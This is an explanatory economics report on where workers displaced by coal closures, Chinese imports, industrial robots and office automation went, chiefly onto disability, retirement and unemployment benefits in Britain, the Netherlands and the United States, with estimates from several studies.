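British coal mining employed more than 700,000 people in 1947 and has since almost disappeared. In 1981 the energy sector, mostly mining, still provided more than 22 percent of men's jobs in the coalfields. When the pits and other heavy industries closed, unemployment rose first. *Welfare reform and recession* describes how, over the following years, many men left the labor market and the number claiming Invalidity Benefit grew. Incapacity Benefit replaced Invalidity Benefit in 1995.

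Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, traced this shift by setting the loss of mining jobs in the coalfields against where the men could have gone, including other jobs, other regions, unemployment and sickness benefits. Much of the adjustment was a rise in the number of men who were neither working nor looking for work, many of whom described themselves as permanently sick. The effects of coal dust and underground work on health cannot fully explain this, because Beatty and Fothergill (2013) also report especially high numbers of claimants in Barrow-in-Furness, a shipbuilding town in the northwest.

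The number of claimants stayed high for decades. By the mid-2010s almost 2.5 million working-age adults in Britain received the main incapacity benefit, and nearly all the areas where at least 10 percent of adults claimed it were old industrial ones. *State of the Coalfields 2024* (2024) reports that one in six people aged 16 to 64 in the former coalfields, just under 600,000 people, still claimed an out-of-work benefit, although recorded unemployment there was low. Most of them cannot be the men who lost the original jobs, because a miner who was 30 during the 1984 strike would have been 70 by 2024. The total also does not measure the damage from the closures, because every part of Britain has people on these benefits. Raising the coalfields' employment rate to the national average would take 90,000 more people in work, equal to about 15 percent of the claimants.

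### The Dutch exit route

In the Netherlands, employers had a direct interest in moving workers onto disability benefits. *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands* (Koning and Lindeboom, 2015) reports that the share of insured workers on disability insurance rose from 4 percent in the late 1960s to about 12 percent in the mid-1980s. In 1990 disability programs cost 4.2 percent of GDP.

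The program covered any loss of earning capacity of 15 percent or more, whether or not the injury or illness came from work. It was more generous to workers than unemployment insurance. Both replaced 70 percent of lost income, but disability benefits had no time limit and did not require recipients to look for work. Collective agreements between unions and employers often raised the rate to 80 or 90 percent in the first years.

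Firing an older worker could cost a Dutch employer three to four years' salary in severance pay. If the worker instead went on sick leave and then disability benefits, the employer avoided that cost, and until 1996 it did not pay for its own employees' sick leave or disability benefits. Koning and Lindeboom cite research by Philip de Jong, which concluded that the disability program had supported the Netherlands' move from industry to services by making mass layoffs easier.

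Early attempts at reform did not last. The government cut benefits in 1993, but collective agreements largely made up the difference. It also began re-examining people on the rolls, which worked but was so unpopular that the government stopped after two years. About 30 percent of the money saved on disability was spent on unemployment insurance and social assistance instead.

From 1996 Dutch employers had to cover their workers' sick pay, and from 1998 their disability premiums rose with the number of their workers who went onto the program. Firms whose premiums had gone up then sent about 15 percent fewer people onto benefits. In 2002 the government introduced the Gatekeeper protocol, which required the employer and the sick worker to assess the problem within six weeks and agree on a return-to-work plan within eight. The benefit agency would not consider a claim without a report on that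 plan. By one estimate, this and related measures cut new awards by about 40 percent. In 2006 the minimum loss of earning capacity needed to qualify for benefits rose from 15 to 35 percent. Enrollment fell from 11 percent of insured workers in 2001 to 7.2 percent in 2012.

Employers found they could avoid some of the charges by using temporary workers, because they did not have to pay for those who became disabled. The share of new awards going to people without permanent contracts rose from 42 percent in 2007 to 55 percent in 2011. The government later decided to charge employers for these workers too.

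*Disability Insurance in the Netherlands*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that some Americans want to copy the Dutch model by requiring rehabilitation before a claim and charging employers for their own workers' benefits. Such rules could discourage firms from using disability benefits to cut staff, but they would do less for workers whose plant has closed. A sick Dutch worker stays on the payroll for up to two years before claiming, which gives the employer time to find him other duties. An American applicant has usually stopped working already, and after a closure he has no employer to go back to.

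### Whether "hidden unemployment" is the right phrase

Researchers in all three countries have described some disability recipients as hidden unemployed. One reason is that applications rise in recessions, while there is little evidence that severe disability does. The American rolls also grew while most measures of the population's health were improving. Using medical information on people who received Dutch disability benefits in the 1980s, Aarts and de Jong estimated that between 33 and 51 percent of recipients were hidden unemployed. In a later study, researchers used the effect of wages and industry growth on new claims to estimate that about a quarter of the people who joined the Dutch program between 1993 and 2002 were really unemployed.

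A person with a serious health problem can still hold a job when employers need workers badly enough. After a layoff, a miner with a bad back may not find a new employer willing to hire him, even though his back is no worse. The legal test is whether he can work, so the same condition becomes more disabling when suitable jobs disappear. Autor and Duggan warned against concluding that the newer recipients were shirking, since a broader definition of disability naturally covers a wider range of illness.

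*The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants in large parts of Britain* defines the hidden unemployed as claimants who could have been expected to have jobs in a fully employed economy. After adjusting for differences in health between places, it still finds a substantial number of them, though fewer than in the early 2000s. It treats their claims as legitimate. On this definition, a claimant can be both disabled and out of work for lack of jobs, and the remedy is more jobs near where he lives.

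Critics of disability programs often claim that recipients would work if the government turned them down. Two American studies tested this by comparing people whose cases went to lenient and strict officials, the method Hyman later used for Trade Adjustment Assistance. In one of them, *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) studied the examiners who make the first decisions on SSDI applications. They estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, the result depended on which examiner they got. Employment among these people would have been 28 percentage points higher two years later if they had not received benefits. The effect ranged from nothing for those with the most severe conditions to about 50 points for those with the least severe.

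French and Song (2014), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, studied the judges who hear appeals and found a similar effect. Benefits reduced labor force participation by 26 percentage points three years after the decision. The effect was smaller for people over 55, the age group in which displaced industrial workers have the most trouble finding new jobs. More than 60 percent of the people a judge turned down were receiving benefits within ten years.

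SSDI keeps some people from working, but most marginal applicants would not have worked without it. If 23 percent of applicants are marginal and benefits stop 28 percent of those from working, stricter examiners could move about 6 of every 100 applicants into jobs. The studies covered all kinds of applicants, not just displaced workers. They also measured employment after applicants had spent months out of work waiting for a decision, and some might have found jobs if they had never applied. Neither study could show how many would have worked if local employers had been hiring, as they were in Appalachia during the coal boom.

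The Dutch reforms made benefits harder to get across the whole country. Relative to healthy men, the share of men in poor health who received any benefit fell by 10 percentage points between 2002 and 2010, while the share who were employed rose by about 5 points. On that rough measure, half of the men who no longer received benefits were working. This is a better result than the American studies would suggest, perhaps because the Dutch intervened while people still had an employer. Koning and Lindeboom also found a growing number of men in poor health who had neither a job nor a benefit.

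## Imports from China: which programs paid, and how much

Studies of mine and mill closures show that displaced workers turned to disability benefits, but they leave open how much support came from other programs. The rise in Chinese imports after 1990 let economists compare most American programs at once. Between 1991 and 2007, annual imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion, adjusted for inflation, while the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. The imports hit some places much harder than others because China competed mainly in labor-intensive goods. By 2007, it supplied more than 40 percent of American imports of luggage, toys, and rubber and plastic footwear, and more than 30 percent of imported furniture and clothing.

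Autor and colleagues' 2013 study (see the first section for its method) compared 722 commuting zones over two periods, 1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2007. It reports results as the effect of an extra $1,000 in Chinese imports per worker. That amount is realistic, since import exposure grew by an average of $1,140 per worker in the 1990s and by another $1,840 over the next seven years.

### From lost jobs to disability benefits

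If import exposure rises by $1,000 per worker in a zone with 100,000 working-age adults, then by these estimates about 770 fewer of them would have jobs than in an otherwise similar zone. About 600 of the missing jobs would be in manufacturing and the rest in other industries, though the estimate for other industries is too imprecise to rule out zero. About 220 more people would be unemployed, and about 550 more would be neither working nor looking for work. Autor and colleagues found no clear sign that people moved away.

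The number of people on Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) would rise by 76. Dividing 76 by 770 gives 10 percent, the basis for the finding that about one in ten people who lost employment went onto SSDI. The researchers did not follow individuals, so they could not check that the new recipients were the people who had lost jobs. Some may have been store clerks who lost work when factory families spent less, or people who were already unemployed and gave up looking. The estimate is also rough, with a 95 percent range of about 21 to 131 new recipients, or 3 to 17 percent of the lost employment.

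Most of the others had no long-term benefit tied to losing work. Older people were the most likely to stop looking for work. Among adults aged 50 to 64, a rise in nonparticipation accounted for 84 percent of the fall in employment, compared with 68 percent among those under 35. Education mattered even more. The employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points among people who had never attended college and 0.42 points among those who had. Autor and colleagues thought the new SSDI recipients were probably also mostly older and less educated, but they had no local data on recipients' age or schooling.

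### Which programs paid

For each $1,000 of import exposure per worker, annual transfer payments rose by about $58 per resident. The table shows how much of the increase each program paid. The ranges, calculated from the study's standard errors, show how uncertain each estimate is. Where the evidence is marked as weak, the range includes zero.

| Program | Increase in annual payments per resident | 95 percent range | Evidence |
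|---|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18 | −$5 to $41 | Weak |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10 | −$1 to $21 | Weak, but close to the usual standard |
| SSDI cash benefits | $8 | $4 to $13 | Strong |
| Income assistance (SSI, cash welfare and SNAP) | $7 | $3 to $12 | Strong |
| Education and training aid, such as student grants | $4 | $1 to $7 | Strong |
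| Unemployment insurance (UI) | $3 | −$1 to $8 | Weak |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) | $0.23 | −$0.10 to $0.56 | Weak |
| All transfers, including programs not listed | $58 | $22 to $94 | Strong |

Medical benefits come first in the table largely because the programs are big. In 2007 they cost $2,564 per resident, so an $18 increase is less than 1 percent and hard to separate from ordinary differences in health spending. SSDI cost $300 per resident, which makes an $8 increase easier to detect. SSDI's full cost is probably higher than the table suggests, because recipients also get Medicare after a waiting period, and that spending appears under medical benefits.

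TAA payments rose by 14 percent, a bigger proportional increase than in any other program. But TAA spent only about $2 per resident in 2007, so the increase added very little money. In the example zone, with about 156,000 residents of all ages, TAA would pay out an extra $36,000 a year, compared with an extra $1.3 million from SSDI. The TAA increase is not much more than the $27,000 the program later spent on each participant. The local TAA figure is especially rough because the researchers had only state totals, which they divided among zones in proportion to UI payments.

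The $3 figure understates how much UI helped displaced workers, because the study compares annual payments in 1990, 2000 and 2007. A worker laid off in 2003 would normally have used up 26 weeks of UI long before 2007, while one who went onto SSDI in 2003 would probably still have been receiving it. The table therefore shows which programs were paying years after many of the layoffs, and captures little of the support workers received in their first months without work.

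Even over a worker's whole remaining career, though, SSDI can cost more than UI. If one of ten men like the 52-year-old in the earlier example received SSDI until 67, he would collect nearly three times as much as all ten could draw from UI.

Autor and colleagues also estimated the national cost. They attributed about half of the import growth to changes within China, such as rising productivity, and calculated that this half had raised annual transfers by $83 per resident by 2007. That is roughly $25 billion a year for a country of about 300 million people. Both figures rely on applying differences between zones to the whole country, which is questionable.

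Most of that money went from taxpayers to other Americans, so it was not a loss to the country. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and the researchers put the resulting loss at about 40 cents for each dollar raised, or $33 per resident a year. They estimated a larger loss, $112 per resident, from people being out of work when they wanted a job.

### How much of the lost income the programs replaced

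Each $1,000 of import exposure reduced annual wage and salary income by $549 per working-age adult. This cannot be compared directly with the $58 increase in transfers, which is an average over all residents, including children and retired people. About 64 percent of residents were of working age, so the two amounts can be put on the same base:

wage loss per resident = $549 × 0.64 = $351

share replaced = $58 ÷ $351 = 16.5 percent, or about a sixth

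In the example zone, residents would lose about $55 million a year in wages and receive about $9 million more in transfers.

Much of that $9 million would not reach households as cash, because Medicare and Medicaid pay doctors and hospitals, and education aid goes largely toward tuition. Without medical and education benefits, the increase is $36 per resident, about a tenth of the lost wages. Some of the retirement money is also offset later, because workers who claim Social Security early receive a smaller monthly payment for life.

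Given the range for total transfers in the table, transfers could have replaced anywhere from 6 to 27 percent of lost wages, if the wage loss itself is exact. The calculation also ignores taxes. People who earn less pay less tax, so their take-home pay fell by less than $351, and transfers covered a somewhat larger share of that loss.

The share is so low partly because much of the lost income came from lower pay rather than lost jobs. Autor and colleagues combined their separate estimates for employment and pay and got a total wage loss of $487 per working-age adult, close to the $549 they had measured directly. Lost jobs accounted for $331 of the $487. The other $156 came from lower pay among people who were still working, almost all of them outside manufacturing. Laid-off factory workers were competing for jobs in local services, and local families had less to spend on those services.

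A waitress whose pay falls from $500 to $496 a week still has her job, and she cannot claim UI, SSDI or TAA for the difference. Small cuts like hers add up to a large sum across a local economy. But even if the $331 from lost jobs were the only loss, the increase in transfers would have covered about 27 percent of it.

The average also hides large differences between people who drew SSDI for years and healthy workers who had nothing after UI ran out.

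### Following the workers

Averages for a zone cannot show what happened to its former factory workers, so Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song (2014) compared workers who started out in industries exposed to Chinese imports with similar workers in other industries. The exposed workers changed firms and industries more often, but their earnings grew more slowly. Workers also lost earnings when imports hit other industries in the same commuting zone. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies that found slower earnings growth among exposed workers in Finland, Germany and Britain.

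Trade with China also created jobs. *You Autor Know* (2025), a critical review from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the 2014 study left out exports and did not separate finished goods from parts and materials that American firms buy. Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo (2024) separated the two using similar methods. Manufacturing employment still fell more in exposed industries, but the effect on total employment changed from negative to positive.

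Autor and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau records to follow people who had manufacturing jobs in 2000. They compared workers whose zones differed by one standard deviation in import exposure, roughly the difference between an average zone and a heavily exposed one. By 2010, the employment rate had fallen almost 1 percentage point more for workers in the more exposed zones. Most of that gap had closed by 2019.

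Most of the exposed workers had stayed where they were. In 2019 they were 2.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to work outside manufacturing in their original zone, and 1.6 points less likely to work in a different zone. Economists had generally expected people to leave places that lost jobs.

The highest-paid third of workers lost jobs during the first decade but had nearly caught up by 2019. Employment fell sharply among the lowest-paid third, who also became less likely to move up into well-paid jobs. The middle third lost jobs too and became more likely to fall into the lowest-paid group. Some in the middle missed out on higher pay even though they kept manufacturing jobs in the same zone.

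The figures showing a recovery by 2019 exclude the workers who were closest to retirement when the imports arrived. The study stopped counting people once they passed 64, so its 2019 figures cover only those who were 45 or younger in 2000. A factory worker who was 52 in 2000 would have dropped out of the comparison in 2013. Workers his age were the most likely to leave the labor force for good, and many would have been on Social Security by 2019.

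### The same places in 2019

The growth in China's share of world manufacturing exports slowed around 2010, so later data can show whether the places hurt by import competition recovered. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that employment rates in these places had still not recovered by 2019. Over the whole period, import competition reduced the share of working-age adults with manufacturing jobs by about 1.5 percentage points. About 86 percent of that loss appeared as a fall in the overall employment rate. Only immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39 left these places in noticeable numbers.

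Income stayed lower too. In this study, the researchers measured exposure as the share of the American market for a zone's products that Chinese imports had taken over. For each percentage point of exposure, income per resident was 3.6 percent lower by 2015 and 2.7 percent lower by 2019 than in less exposed zones. The 2019 estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual level, so there may have been some recovery. Transfer payments per resident were still 4 percent higher.

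UI payments were higher in exposed zones during the first half of the period, but the difference had disappeared by the mid-2010s, as unemployment there fell back toward the level elsewhere. Social Security and Medicare accounted for most of the lasting increase. Autor and colleagues conclude that the programs replaced income mainly for people who had stopped working.

In the longer study, programs for the poor hardly responded, even though incomes had fallen. This conflicts with the $7 increase in income assistance in the 2013 results. The two studies cover different years and measure exposure differently, but the conflict makes the $7 estimate less reliable than its narrow range suggests.

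The longer study allows another check on how much income the programs replaced. Transfers made up about an eighth of personal income in 2000, so a 4 percent increase in transfers would add about 0.5 percent to total income. Total income still fell by 2.7 percent, so income from other sources must have fallen by about 3.2 percent of the total. Transfers therefore replaced about 16 percent of the lost income (0.5 divided by 3.2), or about a sixth, as in the earlier estimate. The two measures are not quite the same, because this one includes business and investment income as well as wages.

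Places with more college graduates recovered better. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent of zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age adults in the Hickory area had manufacturing jobs and 16 percent had a bachelor's degree. In the Raleigh area, 17 percent worked in manufacturing and 34 percent had a degree.

Across all zones with fewer graduates than the national median, each percentage point of import exposure lowered the employment rate by about 2.5 points by 2019, and the population did not shrink in response. In zones with more graduates, many people moved away, and the effect on income per resident had almost disappeared by 2016. Transfer payments rose in both groups. Chinese competition also lowered house prices and local property tax revenue, which a later section covers.

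A place can regain jobs without its former factory workers getting them. Autor and colleagues found in 2025 that exposed zones had added so many jobs after 2010 that their total employment had grown more than that of less exposed zones. More than half of the gains were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in stores and restaurants. Most of the new jobs were in the lowest-paid third, and most went to young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs. Because the population had also grown, the employment rate was still about 1 percentage point lower in 2019 for each standard deviation of exposure. According to Autor and colleagues, the former manufacturing workers stayed in the same places as they aged. Most remained in the labor market, but they did not fully recover their earnings.

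The 2021 study found a small decline in the number of working-age adults in exposed zones, while the 2025 study found an increase. Both found that employment rates there had not recovered.

Some of the long-term increase in Social Security and Medicare payments per resident may reflect an older population, not only displaced workers leaving the labor force early. In the 2025 study, after adjusting for each zone's earlier age mix or population growth, the number of residents over retirement age grew by an extra 3 to 5 percent in exposed zones, compared with 3 percent for working-age adults and 1 to 2 percent for children.

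### Whether a smaller China effect would change the ranking

Several economists have found smaller job losses than the 2013 study did. AEI reports that Rothwell (2017) analyzed the two periods separately and found an effect on manufacturing employment 21 percent smaller for 2000 to 2007 and 63 percent smaller for the 1990s. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2022) made two changes to the method and found an effect 55 percent smaller. Bloom and colleagues (2024) corrected employers' industry classifications, which reduced the effect by 23 percent. When they looked only at the change from 1997 to 2007, both years with a full economic census, the effect was 58 percent smaller.

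Trade statistics count the whole value of a phone shipped from China as a Chinese import, even if it contains American parts. When Jakubik and Stolzenburg (2020) excluded the value that came from the United States, the implied difference in job losses between two zones one standard deviation apart was 55 percent smaller than in the original study.

A few studies cast doubt on whether trade with China reduced manufacturing employment at all. Magyari (2017) compared firms instead of places and found that the more exposed ones did better on manufacturing employment, because cheaper supplies cut their costs and they moved jobs into product lines that faced less competition. This is consistent with the results for commuting zones, since a firm can close a plant in one zone and expand in another. Chaisemartin and Lei (2023) produced three estimates, two of them positive, but all were too imprecise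 to settle the question. By contrast, a 2016 paper by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two coauthors used a different measure of exposure and found an effect nearly three times as large as the original estimate.

AEI also objects to using local comparisons to estimate national job losses, a problem the first section describes. Applying the 2013 estimate to all the growth in Chinese imports from 2000 to 2007 gives about 2 million lost manufacturing jobs, the figure used in the earlier comparison with TAA. Autor and colleagues' main estimate was lower, at 982,000, because they excluded import growth caused by American demand. On that figure, the number of people who got real help from TAA would equal about half of the manufacturing jobs lost to China, rather than the quarter estimated earlier.

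AEI argues that its criticisms also largely apply to the study's other results, but none of the re-estimates it describes covers transfer payments. If every effect were half as large, each $1,000 of import exposure would raise transfers by $29 per resident and lower wages by about $275 per working-age adult. The programs would still replace about a sixth of the loss, and SSDI would still pay about 36 times as much as TAA. The ranking of programs would change only if better methods reduced some estimates much more than others.

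Autor and colleagues ran a partial test of this. They repeated the analysis with five other measures of exposure, including one that left out imported parts and one that subtracted American exports. The effects on transfers and wage income were smaller with every measure, but the increase in transfers remained statistically significant each time. Scaling the earlier calculation to match these results implies that transfers replaced between 17 and 24 percent of lost wages. The researchers did not publish these results by program.

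Studies that find no fall in total employment pose a more serious challenge. Bloom and colleagues found that new jobs in other industries more than made up for the lost manufacturing jobs within exposed zones. If so, it is less clear why transfers rose there. The new jobs may have gone to different people, as the 2025 study found for the years after 2010. A zone could then have more jobs and also more former factory workers on disability or retirement benefits.

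TAA ranks last however these disputes are resolved. Its entire 2007 spending, about $2 per resident, was less than the estimated increase in any other program in the table from just $1,000 of import exposure. SSDI probably paid more than UI over the long run, but the ranges of their estimates overlap, and UI would look more important in a study of the first year after a layoff. The evidence that medical benefits paid the most is weaker still, because the true increase could be anything from zero to $41.

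## Robots and office automation: where the affected workers went

While imports from China were closing some American factories, others were replacing workers with industrial robots, programmable arms that weld, paint, assemble and pack. The United States had 35 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993 and 255 in 2020 (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen 2025, *Robots and Workers*). Car makers bought more robots than any other industry, so job losses were heaviest in Michigan, Indiana and Ohio.

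The best-known estimate of those losses is in Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compared commuting zones from 1990 to 2007, much as the import studies did. It estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. This amounts to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot nationally. Lerch's *Robots and Non-participation in the US* (2020) notes that the local loss was larger, at about six jobs per robot, because people elsewhere share the gains from cheaper goods. By these estimates, robots displaced more than half a million workers between 1993 and 2014, compared with roughly 1 to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports from 2000 to 2007.

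### What people lived on after they stopped working

Lerch used census surveys from 1990 to 2014 to study white men aged 25 to 64 in the places where robots spread. For every ten who lost work, either directly or because local spending fell, about six left the labor force. Lerch found no sign that they moved to less affected areas.

About half of the men who left the labor force were over 55. Another three in ten were between 35 and 54, and one in ten was younger, usually a student. Among men aged 35 to 44 without a college degree, about a third of those who left received disability benefits. Most of the others received neither public benefits nor a pension, and three-quarters of them lived with their parents or with a partner who had a job.

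Older men had more options. Among those aged 55 to 61 without a degree, the share receiving disability benefits was again a third, while the other two-thirds drew on pension plans. Most plans waive the penalty for early withdrawals when a worker leaves his job at 55 or later. From 62, men could claim early Social Security. Much of the support for men in their late fifties came from their own retirement savings, which studies of public payments do not count. The 52-year-old in the earlier example would be too young even for the penalty-free withdrawals.

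Each survey questioned a new sample of people, so these figures show how places changed but cannot track individual workers. Lerch also could not observe Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) directly, and so counted almost any Social Security income before age 62 as a disability benefit.

A later policy brief, *Robots and Non-Participation* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2026), estimates that each additional robot pushed four people out of the labor force between 1993 and 2014. Lerch's earlier estimate was two, but it counted only white men. If each robot eliminated about six local jobs, four departures would mean that two-thirds of the people who lost work stopped looking for it. The share was similar for job losses from Chinese imports, at about 550 of every 770 people. Di Giacomo and Lerch report that people in heavily automated regions left the labor force through early retirement or disability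 insurance.

### Why studies of robots and disability disagree

Robots can raise or lower disability claims. People who lose their jobs have more reason to apply, and losing a job can make them sicker. Lerch found that robots reduced health coverage among people without jobs, increased the share who could not afford a doctor, and led to more long hospital stays for mental disorders. But a robot that takes over heavy lifting may prevent a back injury or allow someone with a bad back to keep working.

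Researchers have found evidence of both a rise and a fall in claims. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani) studied the spread of robots before the Great Recession. *Technological Change and Disability Over the 2000s* (Sloane) looked at falling demand for routine work, which includes both factory and office jobs. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues, 2026) used confidential Social Security records from 557 commuting zones.

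| Study | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2000–2007 | Applications for SSDI and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) | Robots accounted for 12 percent of the rise in SSDI applications and 22 percent of the rise in SSI applications |
| Sloane | 2000–2015 | Share of people on disability insurance | Rose most where demand for routine work fell most |
| Lerch | 1990–2014 | Disability benefits among white men outside the labor force | Rose where robots spread |
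| Altindag and colleagues | 2004–2016 | SSDI applications | Fell by 8 a year per 100,000 working-age residents for each extra robot per thousand workers |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. Altindag and colleagues repeated their analysis with different end dates. When they measured the change from 2004 to 2013, applications had risen slightly more in places with more robots, though the estimate was weakly significant. When they extended the period to 2015 or later, applications had clearly fallen.

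The effect on employment also reversed. Between 2004 and 2007, each extra robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.19 percentage points, almost exactly what Acemoglu and Restrepo had found for earlier years. Between 2013 and 2016, it raised the rate by 0.20 points. Applications rose in the period when robots came with job losses, then fell when the same places were adding jobs.

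The studies also differ in whether they count applications or people on the rolls. An application counts only in the year it is filed, but a successful applicant may stay on the rolls until retirement. Sloane's count of people on disability insurance in 2015 therefore includes people who joined in the early 2000s or during the Great Recession, even if applications had since fallen. The effect was large, with a one-standard-deviation fall in demand for routine work raising disability participation by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

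O'Brien and colleagues found that the increase in disability applications before the recession came mainly from applications that the government eventually denied. Many of these applicants would have spent months out of work waiting for a decision and then received nothing. This finding is hard to reconcile with Lerch's evidence that more men were receiving disability benefits, although Lerch's data also cover the recession and the years after it.

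O'Brien and colleagues also linked robots to 12 percent of the rise in drug overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007. For the same increase in robots, counties in states with more generous Medicaid programs had fewer of these deaths. Health coverage may have protected some people, though those states may also differ in other ways.

### How much of the later decline came from robots

The average commuting zone in Altindag and colleagues' study gained 2.32 robots per thousand workers between 2004 and 2016. For a zone with 100,000 working-age adults, an increase of that size implies 19 fewer SSDI applications a year. About 42 percent of the extra applications in the Great Recession led to benefits. At that rate, the zone would have about eight fewer new recipients each year.

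Across the 557 zones, the estimated drop is about 35,000 applications a year, or just under 2 percent of the total. Altindag and colleagues estimate that each year's drop saves the government $3.4 billion in benefits, with a 95 percent range of $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. Most of that is money SSDI and Medicare would have paid out over many future years. The figure excludes any effect on wages, tax revenue or local public services, which the next section covers.

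An earlier paper from the same project, *Automation and the Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance Applications*, suggested that automation played a much larger role. Its summary attributes about a third of the fall in applications between 2005 and 2019 to automation, which it measures in several ways. El Cheikh Taha, Nunley and colleagues found the largest decline among people aged 35 to 54. In the 2026 study, this group also accounted for the largest part of the total decline, but people aged 55 to 64 had the biggest decline relative to their numbers.

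The effect of robots is difficult to separate from everything else that happened in car-making regions, because the car industry installed 81 percent of new robots in the United States between 2004 and 2016. The study covers 19 industries, but its estimate depends almost entirely on the equivalent of two industries. Altindag and colleagues found similar results when they controlled for changes in local car employment and when they left out the recession and early recovery, but they still describe the concentration in one industry as a limitation.

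The speed of the change is another reason to doubt that safer work explains it. The estimated effect on applications went from an increase of 5 per 100,000 people for the period ending in 2013 to a decrease of 8 for the period ending in 2016. Safer work should reduce disability gradually, as fewer people wear out their backs and joints, whereas a recovery in hiring can reduce applications much faster. Altindag and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deshpande and coauthors that attributes the national decline mainly to better job prospects for less skilled men.

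There is good evidence that robots prevent injuries. Gihleb and coauthors found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robots reduced work injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, according to El Cheikh Taha and colleagues. Altindag and colleagues report that robots also reduced workplace accidents in Italy and workers' compensation claims in South Korea, especially those for permanent disability. But in Norwegian factories, robots increased doctor-certified sick leave, including for back and joint problems among manual workers.

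The American disability estimates only partly fit the injury explanation. Relative to their numbers, women aged 55 to 64 had the largest fall in applications, although they hold few of the jobs in car plants. The estimate for men that age was smaller and too imprecise to rule out no effect. Employment rose most among people aged 55 to 64, which suggests that many older people with health problems stayed in work. Robots may have helped by making jobs easier, but the study did not measure injuries and cannot separate the two explanations.

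### What would change when software replaces desk work

Software that drafts letters or processes claims replaces little heavy physical work, so it would prevent few of the injuries that lead factory workers to apply for SSDI. Job loss could still lead people to apply. If office automation causes lasting job losses, its effect on applications is therefore more likely to resemble the increase before 2008 than the later decline.

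But fewer of these applicants might succeed. SSDI has easier rules for older manual workers who are limited to desk work. These rules would rarely help an office worker with a bad back, because he has usually shown that he can do a desk job. More of the claims might rest on depression or other mental disorders. SSDI also replaces a smaller share of a high salary, so well-paid workers have less to gain from applying.

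The evidence on routine work is mixed. Altindag and colleagues also compared places by the share of their jobs that involved routine tasks in 2005. For each additional percentage point, annual SSDI applications fell by 37 per 100,000 working-age residents, and they fell more among women than men. Sloane, by contrast, found that participation in disability programs rose where demand for routine work fell. Sloane's result is more relevant to displacement, because a place can have many routine jobs without losing them. But the result combines office and factory work, and the effect was stronger for back and joint conditions, so it may mostly reflect manual workers.

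### What happened inside Dutch firms that automated

Dutch records provide more direct evidence on office work because they cover many kinds of software and track individual workers. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) links a survey of firms' automation spending to their employees' earnings. The survey covered outside services for technologies such as automated customer service, self-checkout machines and warehouse systems. Firms in information and communication spent the most per worker.

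The 2019 draft of *Automatic Reaction* uses spending to identify when a firm automated. It defines an automation event as a year in which the firm's automation spending, as a share of its other costs, was at least three times its average share in all other years. A firm that normally spent 1 percent would therefore have an event if it spent 3 percent or more. About 30 percent of the 36,490 firms had at least one event between 2000 and 2016.

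Firms that automate may differ from firms that never do, so the economists compared workers at automating firms with similar workers at firms that automated several years later. They focused on people who had been with their employer for at least three years. The two groups' earnings had followed the same path before the first group's firms automated.

Bessen and colleagues found that in the five years after a firm automated, its workers lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings, mainly because they worked fewer days. Losses were larger for older workers, people with a middle level of education and those at smaller firms. The study found no such losses when firms invested in computers.

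For someone earning $50,000, a 9 percent loss is $4,500, far below the $90,000 that the 52-year-old in the earlier example could expect to lose over ten years. But the Dutch average includes everyone who had been at the firm for three years, and most of them kept their jobs. If the whole loss fell on one worker in ten, that worker would lose 90 percent of a year's pay.

Workers also left gradually. In the fifth year, they were 3.6 percentage points more likely to leave the original firm than workers in the comparison group, whose rate was 8.8 percent. A slow rise in departures is harder for officials to notice than a mass layoff, which puts many people out of work at once, and harder to attribute to a machine.

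The 2019 draft, which shows which benefits these workers received, put their average loss at 11 percent of a year's earnings, or 3,839 euros, slightly more than the published study did. Extra benefits replaced 514 euros, about 13 percent of the loss. American transfer payments replaced a share close to this, one-sixth, after the rise in Chinese imports, although that figure comes from comparing places and includes health coverage and pensions.

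All of the extra benefits came from unemployment insurance (UI). Disability payments fell slightly, because some part-time workers with a partial disability benefit lost it when they changed jobs. By then, the Netherlands had made disability benefits much harder to get. The share of workers who retired early within five years was 0.3 percentage points higher than the usual 1.7 percent.

UI replaced surprisingly little of the lost earnings. For most of the period, Dutch benefits paid 75 percent of former wages for two months and then 70 percent, for up to 38 months, subject to a ceiling. But workers at automating firms spent an average of only 18 extra days without a job over five years. That is about 5 percent of a year, which accounts for roughly half of the lost earnings. The other half is hard to explain, because the draft attributes the entire loss to time out of work and finds no significant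 fall in daily pay. Still, a benefit that pays claimants 70 percent of their wages can replace only a small share of the total loss.

### Workers whose own employer had not automated

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen studied Dutch firms that imported robots between 2009 and 2020. After a firm adopted robots, wages were 5.4 percent lower for manual workers in routine jobs and similar groups, and 3.4 percent higher for other workers. Much of this difference reflected who worked at these firms. Among the same people followed over time, wages fell about 1 percent in the first group and rose 1.5 percent in the second. Unemployment insurance does not cover a 1 percent pay cut for someone who still has a job.

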